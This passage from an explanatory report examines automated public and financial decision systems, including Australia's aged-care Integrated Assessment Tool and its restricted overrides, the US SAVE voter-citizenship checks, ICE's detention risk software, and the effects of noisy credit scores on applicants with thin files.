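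The federal ruling on Arkansas's letters drew on a principle from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court considered New York's practice of stopping welfare payments first and offering a full hearing afterwards. The Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a hearing before the payments stop, because an eligible person might otherwise lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The recipient must get notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and to question adverse witnesses, and a decision from an impartial official who explains it.

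HMRC did the reverse when it suspended Child Benefit and then asked parents for evidence. The best argument for HMRC's side is in Justice Hugo Black's dissent in *Goldberg*, which warned that if governments cannot easily stop payments, they may investigate applicants for longer before paying them anything. Six years later, the court limited the principle when it allowed the government to end disability insurance payments before a full hearing. Medicaid's rules are more protective, and generally keep existing services in place for someone who appeals before a cut takes effect.

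People have little use for a hearing if they cannot find out what to contest. Idaho's Medicaid agency used a formula, the "budget tool", to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, the agency did not explain why in its letters and treated the formula as a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula.

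Disclosure changed the case by showing that Idaho had discarded about two-thirds of its records as unusable before fitting the formula to the rest. No participant could have learned this from checking her own assessment. In 2015 the federal appeals court upheld an order protecting people whose budgets had been cut without proper notice. In 2016 the trial judge ruled that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process, and in a later settlement the state agreed to develop a new one. The Arkansas plaintiffs never got a ruling on their formula's reliability.

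### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia began using a formula of this kind nationally on 1 November 2025, when it launched Support at Home, a programme that pays for older people's nursing, personal care and help around the house. An assessor visits and completes a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. It contains 11 *clinically validated instruments*, which are short standard tests that researchers have checked against the conditions they measure. The tests cover areas such as mobility, memory, continence and depression, and assessors use only those that seem relevant to the person.

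The software then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing support, according to HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged-care publication. At launch, these ranged from about A$10,700 to about A$78,100 a year. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money, so either the amount or the wait can be wrong even when the other is right.

The government and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* both describe the tool as rule-based, and HelloCare reports that the department responsible insists it is not artificial intelligence. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a collection of internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, describes a more complicated formula. It considers what a person can do, then how well their existing help meets their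 needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others like it. According to an official's email of October 2025, the published rules set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations behind the third.

A regression equation gets its weights from past cases, like the learned system in the grandmother example. The Australian tool is therefore partly rule-based and partly learned, even though it always gives the same result for the same answers. The third layer could serve someone poorly if their complications were rare in the data, even if no rule looked wrong.

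### What the trial tested

The data came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to judge whether the data were good enough for building a classification system. Its review, one of the released papers, found that assessors had used the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression with under 3% of participants. They had also used the memory tests very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

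Under 3% of 22,002 is fewer than 660 people. The reviewers thought the likely reason was harmless, since assessors gave these tests only to people who met certain criteria. But 660 people spread over eight funding levels is about 80 per level, and far fewer would also have had, say, dementia and nobody at home. The department's later data must have helped. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the classification algorithm. At just under 3%, those would include nearly 6,000 people for each of the three scales, though few of them would have any particular rare combination of circumstances.

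Taylor Fry's approval covered only the data, not the models that the department was building from them. The firm assumed that the classification would at first run alongside funding decisions without determining them, and it called such a period prudent before full implementation. It considered it important that a human might still make the final decision, and it said that whether the system would work well enough to remove that human was out of scope. It also urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely solely on Taylor Fry's opinion.

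These limits help to explain why people disagree about whether the tool was tested. Aged Care Guide, an information service for families, reports evidence to a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. The department points to its 22,000 live trials. Both statements can be accurate, because assessors tried out the questions in 2023 and the department used their answers to develop the formula. Trying out the questions doesn't show whether people get enough care when the finished formula sets binding awards.

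### How assessors lost the override

In May 2025 the official guide for assessors still let them accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare. It also encouraged them to consider the older person's goals and add their own recommendations. This kind of *override* lets assessors adjust the result for a case the tool's designers didn't anticipate, provided they notice it.

The released papers show how the department closed that route in the weeks before the launch. An email of 14 October 2025 explained that a *delegate*, the official who formally approves an assessment, was legally required to classify people according to criteria in the new aged care rules. A message drafted for release on 31 October, the day before the programme began, told assessors that under a revised manual they could now override the result only to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or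 a place in residential care. They should not use the override to move someone to a different level, such as from level 3 to level 4, a change that would have been worth about A$7,700 a year.

Managers also received talking points for phoning the organisations that employ assessors. These described the change as a clarification, although the same document said the permitted circumstances were "now limited". An assessor who planned to recommend ongoing home support had to accept the level the software produced. The department would monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance as part of managing each organisation's contract, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

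One prepared question was whether assessors could override the outcome for First Nations people. The answer was that they could not, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests. Another question was whether the formula would take account of hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The reply described the three layers of the calculation and explained that people with similar characteristics and needs would get the same funding. That reasonably describes how the formula treats circumstances it measures, but it does not help a person whose extenuating circumstance the formula does not measure.

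In HMRC's crackdown, officials made each decision but had little information beyond the data match. Australian assessors, by contrast, may have spent an hour or more in the person's home and know a great deal about her, but they cannot act on what they know if it contradicts the classification. The delegate who approves the classification cannot change the level either.

### Motor neurone disease and the single visit

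Motor neurone disease destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. People commonly live two to three years after diagnosis, although some live much longer, and many lose the ability to walk, use their hands, speak and swallow. Australians who develop it at 65 or older generally cannot join the national disability insurance scheme, so they depend on aged care.

A hypothetical patient can walk with a frame and feed herself when the assessor visits in March. The assessor records this accurately, and the formula gives her a moderate level of funding. By August she can't lift a spoon, and the funding no longer meets her needs. Another person with the same scores might have arthritis that will barely change in a year. If the formula gives them both the same funding because they had similar abilities on the day of the visit, it will remain suitable only for the person with arthritis.

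An assessor who knows motor neurone disease would allow for how quickly it progresses, and before the override was narrowed she might have been able to act on that judgment. The third layer could in principle do the same by adding weight for the diagnosis, but without the equations families could not check whether it did or whether the weight was large enough. Assessors can still recommend the separate end-of-life pathway, which offers more intensive help, but it is meant for people expected to live three months or less. A person with the disease may need a great deal of care long before then.

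Long waits make the mismatch worse. The audit office reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. After the assessment, the priority algorithm determines who waits longest for funding. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait, and people in their nineties who were told they could wait a year.

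MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argues that the system is harming people with motor neurone disease and calls for scrutiny of the algorithm as well as the complaints about it. MND Australia represents these patients, so it hears from those the system has failed. Its evidence shows a serious problem for one group but cannot establish how often the tool misjudges older people in general.

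Critics have also raised a more technical objection. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* warns that the error rates of the 11 instruments compound when the tool combines them. For illustration, if an assessor used all 11 and each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be:

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

This overstates the risk for most people, because assessors rarely need every instrument and many errors would not change a person's level. Still, it shows why validating each instrument separately does not validate the total. An expert who helped design the system is among those unhappy with it, according to the article.

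### The department's case for standard rules

The department makes a serious argument that aged-care funding is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently. Under a fixed budget, an assessor who generously raises one client's level may leave less money for somebody she never meets. Two people with the same needs should not get different amounts because one had a more sympathetic assessor or a more persuasive relative. Discretion can also be abused, as when staff at the Boston Housing Authority coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies.

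But consistent funding is fair only to the extent that the formula compares people on the facts that matter. If it gives the same funding to the woman with motor neurone disease and the man with stable arthritis, it treats them consistently on the facts it counts but misses the most important difference between them. The argument for standard rules is strongest for the large majority of people whose differences the questionnaire captures.

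Consistency also doesn't require a complete ban on overrides. The software already prompts assessors for a reason whenever they override a result, and the department already planned to monitor how each organisation used the power. It could have investigated assessors who overrode results too often or only ever raised the level. A pattern of overrides for one disease would also have been evidence that the formula handled that disease badly. By forbidding overrides, the department lost some of the information it would need to improve the formula, although it promised to monitor outcomes and invite feedback.

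The department's legal argument is harder to answer. The rules prescribe criteria for every level, and the department told assessors that these leave no room for a different ongoing classification. If that reading is right, restoring the override would require changing the law, not just the manual. But the government wrote the rules, so the argument explains why assessors cannot depart from the formula without justifying that restriction.

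### Complaints, reviews and a possible way out

An older person or their registered supporter has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask for a review. Aged Care Guide reports 989 requests, compared with 170 in 2024–25. Among the outcomes it lists, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

When reviewers affirmed or changed a decision, they changed it 59% of the time. That is a high rate, but people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so it does not mean that 59% of all assessments are wrong. A reviewer might also have corrected a wrong answer on the questionnaire, so the formula was not necessarily at fault each time. People may have withdrawn requests because they got what they wanted another way or gave up, and some requests may have been withdrawn because the person died. More than half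 of the listed requests ended without a decision on whether the person had the right level of support.

A correction helps when an assessor has ticked the wrong box. At launch, delegates had 42 days to request one. The government changed the correction process in June 2026, but HelloCare considered the change inadequate. A correction cannot help the woman with motor neurone disease, whose answers were all true, or anyone like the Arkansas amputee.

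Political pressure had been building since the launch. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister in February whether the reforms were "robo aged care". Twenty-one federal politicians signed a letter calling for human oversight, and the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. In a July submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care argued for a "preventive reset" of the programme. According to the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program*, the Senate inquiry's terms include fees, prices and older people's access to services, and it is due to report on 24 November 2026.

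In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation. HelloCare reported at the time, in *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026), that the investigation would cover complaints about the tool but not the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

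The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman confirmed that assessors have no legal power to replace a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to business rules and algorithms. The other was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

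The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, the official who emailed colleagues about the regression equations had written that the algorithm was not a black box, because independent experts could scrutinise it. They were using the term differently, since a formula can be simple enough for a statistician to check and still be a mystery to everyone outside the department. On 6 October the department published information about the classification algorithm, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts would be able to use it to reproduce a person's result. Idaho's experience suggests that outside scrutiny matters, since disclosure there exposed weaknesses that individual appeals had not.

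The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or measure how often they were wrong. The findings therefore support criticism of the missing override and the poor explanations much better than they support any claim that most awards are too low. The Ombudsman did note, however, that the department's trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, so they are weak evidence that the current version works.

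The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

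Much will depend on the stage at which the new route begins. If it works like an ordinary review, an assessor who can see during the home visit that the level is wrong will still have to accept it, and the family will then have to apply for someone else to confirm the error. For a person with motor neurone disease, even a successful review could be decided after her needs have changed again.

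## US citizenship and detention tools that lacked the right record or option

Australia's assessors had to accept the funding level that the software produced. Two tools run by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) give advice that officials can in principle reject. Election officials use one, SAVE, to identify registered voters who may not be citizens, but it can miss the record showing that someone became a citizen. Immigration officers use the other, the Risk Classification Assessment, to help decide whether to detain a person, and in June 2017 it lost the option of recommending release.

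### What SAVE was built to check

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) programme began in 1987 to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), a branch of DHS, runs it. For most of its history, an official had to enter an immigration number and pay to look up one person at a time. Benefits offices could do this because immigrants who applied could show their papers, but election offices mostly couldn't because people don't give an immigration number when they register to vote. Fewer than a dozen states had agreements to check voters with SAVE before 2025, according to *What Is the SAVE System?*, an explainer from Campaign Legal Center, which is suing over Texas's use of the system.

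In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give states free access to citizenship data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's judgment in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) identifies three major changes to SAVE that followed. The system now covered citizens born in the United States, drew on Social Security records, and let states search for many people at once. DHS launched the new version on 22 May. A USCIS official later said his team had tested and deployed it in two weeks, according to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. By September, Texas had uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters.

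### One search, from the voter roll to the letter

A hypothetical voter moved from Peru to Texas on a work visa in 2010, got a Social Security number that year, and became a citizen in 2020. Texas uploads her name, date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number to SAVE, along with everyone else's. SAVE opens a separate case for each person.

USCIS then sends her details to the Social Security Administration. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements “SAVE” Program* (2025), Social Security reports whether the name, date of birth and number match its files and whether the person has died. It also returns a one-letter citizenship code. "A" means a US citizen, "B" means a legal immigrant who may work, and four other letters cover students and smaller groups. Some people born abroad have no code, only a marker that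 they are foreign-born.

A code of "A" would have confirmed her citizenship, but hers is "B", which was correct in 2010, so SAVE looks for a newer record at DHS and the State Department. DHS holds her naturalisation record, but as of December 2025, SAVE could not search those files without her immigration number, which Social Security often lacks. A US passport might still clear her, because USCIS connected SAVE to passport data in late 2025. If she has never applied for one, SAVE reports her as a possible noncitizen.

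It is unclear how closely anyone at USCIS looks at such a result. The agency told PolitiFact's Putterman (2026) that its staff manually check for inconsistencies when SAVE flags someone who claims to be a citizen. But according to the DHS assessment quoted in NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, searches by Social Security number do not allow the second and third rounds of review that SAVE otherwise offers. States use this kind of search on their voter rolls.

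The state decides what to do when SAVE cannot confirm a voter's citizenship. Texas had agreed with USCIS to do additional checks in these cases and to contact the voter only if those checks failed. It sent the names to its counties and told them to investigate. Many counties simply mailed the voter a letter asking for proof of citizenship.

### Citizens whose records call them noncitizens

The Peruvian-born voter's Social Security record is out of date because the agency has historically relied on people to come in and report a change of citizenship. Many new citizens have no reason to do so, since their Social Security number stays the same and they were already allowed to work.

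A second group became citizens through a parent. Anthony Nel moved from South Africa to Texas at age eight. His parents naturalised when he was a teenager, and as a minor with a green card he became a citizen automatically. People like him don't have to apply for their own citizenship certificate, so government databases may still list them as green card holders. USCIS warns in a fact sheet that SAVE may be unable to confirm their citizenship. Nel has a US passport and had been voting for almost ten years when Denton County wrote to him in 2025 to say he might not be a citizen.

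Social Security's records also have gaps for people born in the United States, because the agency began recording citizenship only about 40 years ago, as the Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) points out. But most of the mistakes counties have reported involve people born abroad.

The citizenship codes served Social Security's own purposes and were not designed to show who could vote 15 years later. Their weakness was well known by the time DHS connected them to voter rolls. The district court found that the agencies had used citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable".

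### How many of the flagged voters were citizens

Local checks give very different answers:

| Place | Voters flagged | Evidence that some were citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 14 proved it |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | at least 10%, and likely up to 21% |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 were eligible to vote |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 dropped off a revised list |
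| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 dropped off a revised list |

Texas flagged 2,724 people, about 0.015% of its voters. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune surveyed the 177 counties that had received names, and 97 supplied data after checking driver's licence records or writing to voters. More than 5% of the flagged voters in those counties proved to be citizens.

That is a minimum, because it leaves out citizens who never answered the letter. In Denton County, 14 voters had proved their citizenship by December 2025 (ProPublica and The Texas Tribune later reported 12). Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and clerks had registered them by mistake. The county cancelled the registrations of the remaining 56, including Nel, because they had not sent proof. So at least 15 of the 84 were citizens, and as many as 70 could have been, for an error rate between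 18% and 83%.

Texas already held evidence that could have narrowed this range. The state's Department of Public Safety requires proof of citizenship from anyone who registers to vote while getting a driver's licence. In seven counties, 193 of 565 flagged voters had registered that way, according to the election news site Votebeat. Some of those registrations may also have been errors, but the department's records were an obvious place to look. Potter County asked the department and quickly cleared three of its nine flagged voters. The state requested a full comparison only after it had sent out the lists, much as HMRC checked payroll records only after it had stopped parents' payments.

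Missouri at first searched for only about 6,000 voters whose citizenship it had some reason to doubt. In early November 2025, USCIS wrote to Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had flagged were in fact citizens. Missouri sent the corrected lists to its counties and told clerks to block everyone on them from voting while the state checked. The lists for seven of the state's ten most populous counties contained more than 1,200 names.

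The corrected lists were also badly wrong. Boone County's clerk, Brianna Lennon, found that one of her staff had registered the second person on her list at his naturalisation ceremony. About 70 clerks from both parties complained to the speaker of the Missouri House. In January the state sent out much shorter lists and told counties to restore the people it had removed. USCIS had told Missouri that a result might have changed because SAVE did not have passport data during the first search. When a reporter asked whether it was a problem to bar voters before verifying the findings, Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that was a "good point".

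The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE in December 2026. According to Stella's *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*, the study found that SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked and that 22% of those flagged were citizens. The think tank considers the true share "likely higher".

USCIS's official accuracy figure for SAVE covers only staff's manual reviews of records, The Washington Times (2026) reports. The agency told Congress that this figure was 98% in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and it lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The figure does not measure how many of the voters on a state's list are citizens.

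### Why a very accurate search can produce a bad list

SAVE can be right about almost every voter and still be wrong about a large share of those it flags, because noncitizens are so rare on voter rolls. In an illustrative example, a state has 1,000,000 registered voters, of whom 200 are not citizens. Its search tool catches 95% of the noncitizens and wrongly flags only one citizen in 10,000:

correct flags = 200 × 0.95 = 190

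wrong flags = 999,800 × 0.0001 ≈ 100

share of flags that are wrong = 100 ÷ (190 + 100) ≈ 34%

The tool makes about 110 mistakes in a million searches (100 citizens flagged and 10 noncitizens missed), so it is about 99.99% accurate. Yet a third of the people it flags are citizens. Citizens outnumber noncitizens 5,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among citizens makes the number of wrong flags comparable to the number of correct ones.

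If a benefits agency used the same tool on a million applicants, half of them noncitizens, it would get 475,000 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, or about one mistake in every 9,500 flags. A record system can therefore work well for its original purpose and much worse on a voter roll, even if its data is equally good in both cases.

The errors also aren't spread evenly among citizens. If 50,000 of the citizens in the example were born abroad, and all 100 wrong flags were for people in that group, their risk would be one in 500, while other citizens would face none.

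The real figures are of a similar size. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports the government's count of more than 65 million voters verified and 28,635 flagged. If 22% of those flagged were citizens, that would be about 6,300 people, or one in every 10,000 voters checked. This estimate is rough because the think tank's 22% comes from a different set of searches. The official 98% cannot describe the same thing, because a 2% error rate across 65 million searches would mean 1.3 million mistakes, about 45 times the number of people SAVE flagged.

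### The government's defence, and the position after the 2026 elections

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, accepts that the system cannot always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He argues that SAVE confirms citizenship where it can, leaves states to look into the remaining cases, and does not remove anyone from a voter roll.

Utah officials compared two million voters with driver's licence data and could not settle the status of 71,314 people. SAVE reduced that number to 8,836, according to the FactCheck.org article *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*. State staff then reviewed the records and reduced it to 486, to whom they sent letters. Utah ultimately confirmed one noncitizen on its rolls, who had never voted. SAVE spared staff a great deal of work by clearing more than 62,000 people, but if Utah had sent letters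 to everyone SAVE didn't clear, it would have sent about 18 times as many. The Bipartisan Policy Center likewise considers the tool useful for confirming that voters are eligible but not for proving that they aren't.

Counties have also found real noncitizens through SAVE, including the 14 whom Denton County's clerks had registered by mistake. None of the 14 had voted.

Broderick's defence is weaker when a state acts on a flag before anyone checks it, as Missouri did. He has also said that DHS refers voters flagged as noncitizens for possible criminal investigation. By March 2026 the department's investigators had received more than 20,000 names, so a flag can have consequences even if the state handles it carefully.

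In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the district court set aside the 2025 version of SAVE. She found that some members of the groups that sued had lost their registrations after SAVE wrongly identified them as noncitizens, but she based her ruling on federal privacy, Social Security and administrative law. Congress had passed the Privacy Act in 1974 partly to stop the government from building a central data bank on its citizens.

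The Supreme Court put her ruling on hold on 25 September. The majority reasoned that the ruling stopped the government from helping states investigate individual voters, which federal law permits even just before an election. Three justices dissented. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens.

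The order came too late to make much difference to the November elections. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found that the administration's campaign had not produced large purges. Now that the elections have passed, states have more freedom to act on bulk searches. The Supreme Court's order is temporary and does not settle whether the new SAVE is lawful.

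The Bipartisan Policy Center proposes that Congress instead adapt Help America Vote Verification, a system Social Security created in 2004 to check voters who register with Social Security numbers. The system does not currently check citizenship. If it used the same citizenship codes, the Peruvian-born voter would still be coded "B" unless Social Security also updated its records.

### ICE removes "release" from its software

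Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and detains immigrants, has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to assess how likely a person is to abscond and how dangerous they are to the public. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first paper to make its method public. In 2015, ICE removed bond, a payment that secures release, from the options the software gave officers, according to data that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained and The Intercept (2020) reported.

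On 5 June 2017 ICE removed "release" as well. The software could now recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and ICE also changed it to make two-thirds fewer referrals. The software began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

A hypothetical man has no criminal record, a steady job and three children at local schools. The software has all these facts and gives him the lowest possible score for both flight risk and danger. In May 2017 it could have recommended his release, but by July the most lenient result available was referral to a supervisor. His record is complete, but the software no longer has the right option, whereas SAVE fails the Peruvian-born voter because it lacks a record.

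The designers had provided for people like him until ICE removed that provision, so strictly speaking he is not an unanticipated case. Above the Law (2018), citing a Reuters report, describes the change as made to conform to President Trump's policies. An ICE spokesman confirmed the change but noted that staff could override the recommendation.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) tested how much that override mattered in practice by comparing decisions made just before and just after 5 June 2017. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The people ICE processed in late May were probably much like those it processed in mid-June, so the software most likely caused the drop.

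Officers could have prevented this by overriding the software more often, but they did so only slightly more than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. Before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may defer to the tool because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges in criminal bail cases, who are independent, reject similar tools' recommendations far more often.

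The study cannot separate the effect of removing "release" from that of other changes to the risk scores, and it has no data on race or nationality. If the share of people detained rose from about 90% to about 95%, the software can have increased detentions by only about 6%, whereas Above the Law claims that the change caused them to triple in 2017. For the man in the example, it is more relevant that people's chances of release halved, from about 10% to about 5%.

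### Who has to prove what, and by when

A flagged voter in Texas has 30 days from the county's letter to prove that she is a citizen. If she doesn't reply, or the post office returns the letter with no forwarding address, state law requires officials to cancel her registration. She can get it back immediately by showing proof, but only if she knows it was canceled. Nel discovered his cancellation by looking himself up online.

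Proof of citizenship can be hard to find. Without his passport, Nel would have needed his South African birth certificate and a parent's naturalisation certificate. In a survey for the University of Maryland and the advocacy group VoteRiders, 7% of adult citizens in Texas, and 12% of those under 30, lacked easy access to citizenship documents.

Florida also allows 30 days, but voters can request a formal hearing to contest the finding. Missouri suspended people first and planned to write later to those still on its lists, giving them 90 days. The longer deadline is less helpful if voters cannot vote during that time.

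Proving citizenship to the county may not correct the federal record. DHS tells people to write in with proof of identity and status, and may then refer them to the agency whose record is wrong. Texas counties must send copies of voters' proof to the state, which shares them with USCIS. In April 2026 the Texas secretary of state asked USCIS to tell her office if it could confirm that anyone it had flagged was a citizen. Votebeat reported in July that the agency had not replied.

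ICE's software leaves people with less to contest than a wrongly flagged voter has. The voter can clear the flag with a single document, but the man with the low risk scores has no error to correct, and he is in custody from the start. In 2017, many detainees could ask an immigration judge to release them on bond, and they generally had to prove that they were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. They faced no 30-day limit, but they stayed in detention while they gathered evidence.

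Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that when software removes a lawful option, that option also disappears from the official record that judges review, so they have no reason to ask why nobody considered it. Talbert proposes that agencies disclose such design choices and, when a change substantially affects outcomes, consider whether the law requires public notice and comment first. Arkansas lost its home-care formula because it skipped notice and comment. Hausman found that ICE officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain, so ICE would have a weak defense if it argued that officers are free to reject the software's recommendations.

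## Credit and tenant scores for people with little or unusual history

SAVE and ICE's detention software follow rules that officials chose, whereas credit scores are learned from past borrowers' records. They work best for applicants who resemble many of those borrowers. A recent immigrant with one credit card has a credit record that resembles few of theirs. Landlords screen tenants with similar scores, which can also go wrong by leaving out a fact that most landlords would want to know.

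### How past repayment becomes a score

A scoring company takes credit reports from some past date and looks up which borrowers later fell behind, usually by 90 days or more within two years. It then fits a formula like the one in the grandmother's fraud check, using facts such as the number of accounts, the age of the oldest one, missed payments, and how much of their credit limits people use. Here p is the probability of default, which the company converts into a three-digit number:

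score = a + b × ln((1 − p) ÷ p)

The constants a and b only set the scale. A company might choose them so that at 600 points, 20 people repay for every one who defaults, and each extra 20 points doubles those odds. The lender then picks a cut-off.

When an applicant has few or no records, the formula has little data to use. The company may decline to give her a score, and the lender then turns her down or asks for other evidence, such as payslips. Or the company may *impute* the missing facts, meaning it fills in typical values, such as the average age of an account.

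Some models use a default branch instead. A *decision tree* sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the oldest account more than five years old?", with a branch for each answer. If the answer is missing, some popular software sends the applicant down a default branch, which is whichever one gave the smaller error in training. If most past applicants with no account age had gone bankrupt and closed all their accounts, the default branch would lead to a high estimate of risk. A woman who repaid loans in India for 20 years and has just moved to Ohio would go down the same branch, because US credit reports generally leave out foreign loans.

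An applicant without a score can find out that she lacks one. But when a system fills in missing data with estimates or falls back on a default rule, it produces a score that looks like anyone else's, so errors can go unnoticed.

### How many people have no score

In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010. Ten years later CFPB (2025) cut that figure to 13.5 million and added an estimate for December 2020:

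| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record without a score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The bureau's old data set omitted people whose reports contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the bureau counted them as having no record. Most of them had a record that the scoring model could not use.

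The revised estimate of the share of adults without a credit score in 2010 is 18.4%, barely below the earlier 19.3%. That share includes both people with no credit record and people whose record can't be scored, and the title of American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* fits only the first group. If a lender requires a score, having an unscored record is not much better than having no record.

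In 2020 about 7 million adults had no credit record, and another 25 million had a record but no score. More than half of those 25 million had "stale" records with no recent activity. A retired widow who has paid off her house and uses cash could be one of them. The rest had too few accounts or too short a payment history. The number of people without a score depends on the scoring model, since some companies will score a record that others won't.

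### The repayments that lenders never see

A lender learns whether someone will repay only by lending to them. Suppose it refuses everyone with fewer than three accounts. Some of them would have repaid in full, but the lender has no record of this, so nothing in its data contradicts the rule. Analysts call estimating these missing outcomes *reject inference*. They often skip it and test a score only on accepted applicants, so they learn little about the people the lender refused.

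A refusal also keeps the applicant's file thin, because a loan she didn't get can't add to her history. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, call this persistence "credit score hysteresis", after a term economists use for unemployment that outlasts its original cause. A refused borrower cannot prove that she would have repaid, whereas parents caught by HMRC's checks could phone and say that they had never left the country.

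### Right on average, wrong about her

Thin files make scores *noisy*, meaning that a person's score may be far from her true reliability in either direction. A sensible lender trusts a noisy signal less and relies more on what it knows about similar people. A simple version of Blattner and Nelson's model is:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

The group might be everyone with only two accounts. The weight w depends on how much people in the group really differ and how noisy their files are:

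w = variance of true reliability ÷ (variance of true reliability + variance of noise)

Suppose true reliability varies around the group average with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the noise in a thick file has a standard deviation of 5, then w = 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8. If the noise in a thin file has a standard deviation of 20, then w = 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2.

Now set the group average at zero. A woman is truly 10 points above it, and her file happens to show exactly that. The lender accepts anyone it estimates at 5 or more:

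thick file: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the lender accepts her

thin file: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so the lender refuses her

She is equally reliable in both cases and has the same signal. To get the loan with a thin file, she would need a signal of 25.

The lender's estimate is still right on average, since people with thin files and a signal of 10 have an average true reliability of 2. Individuals vary widely around that average, though. If both reliability and noise follow bell curves, about 37% of them are above the cut-off. The lender refuses everyone in the group because it cannot identify those applicants. An auditor who compared predicted with actual reliability for the whole group would find no error.

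Noise also helps some people. If the cut-off were 5 points below the group average, a man whose true score was 10 points below average would get an estimate only 2 points below average on a thin file, so the lender would accept him. Reliable people lose most when the cut-off is above their group's average.

### How noisy mortgage applicants' scores are

Blattner and Nelson measured this noise in the US mortgage market using anonymised credit reports on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to data on their homes, lenders and circumstances. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, and inferred applicants' race and ethnicity from names and addresses.

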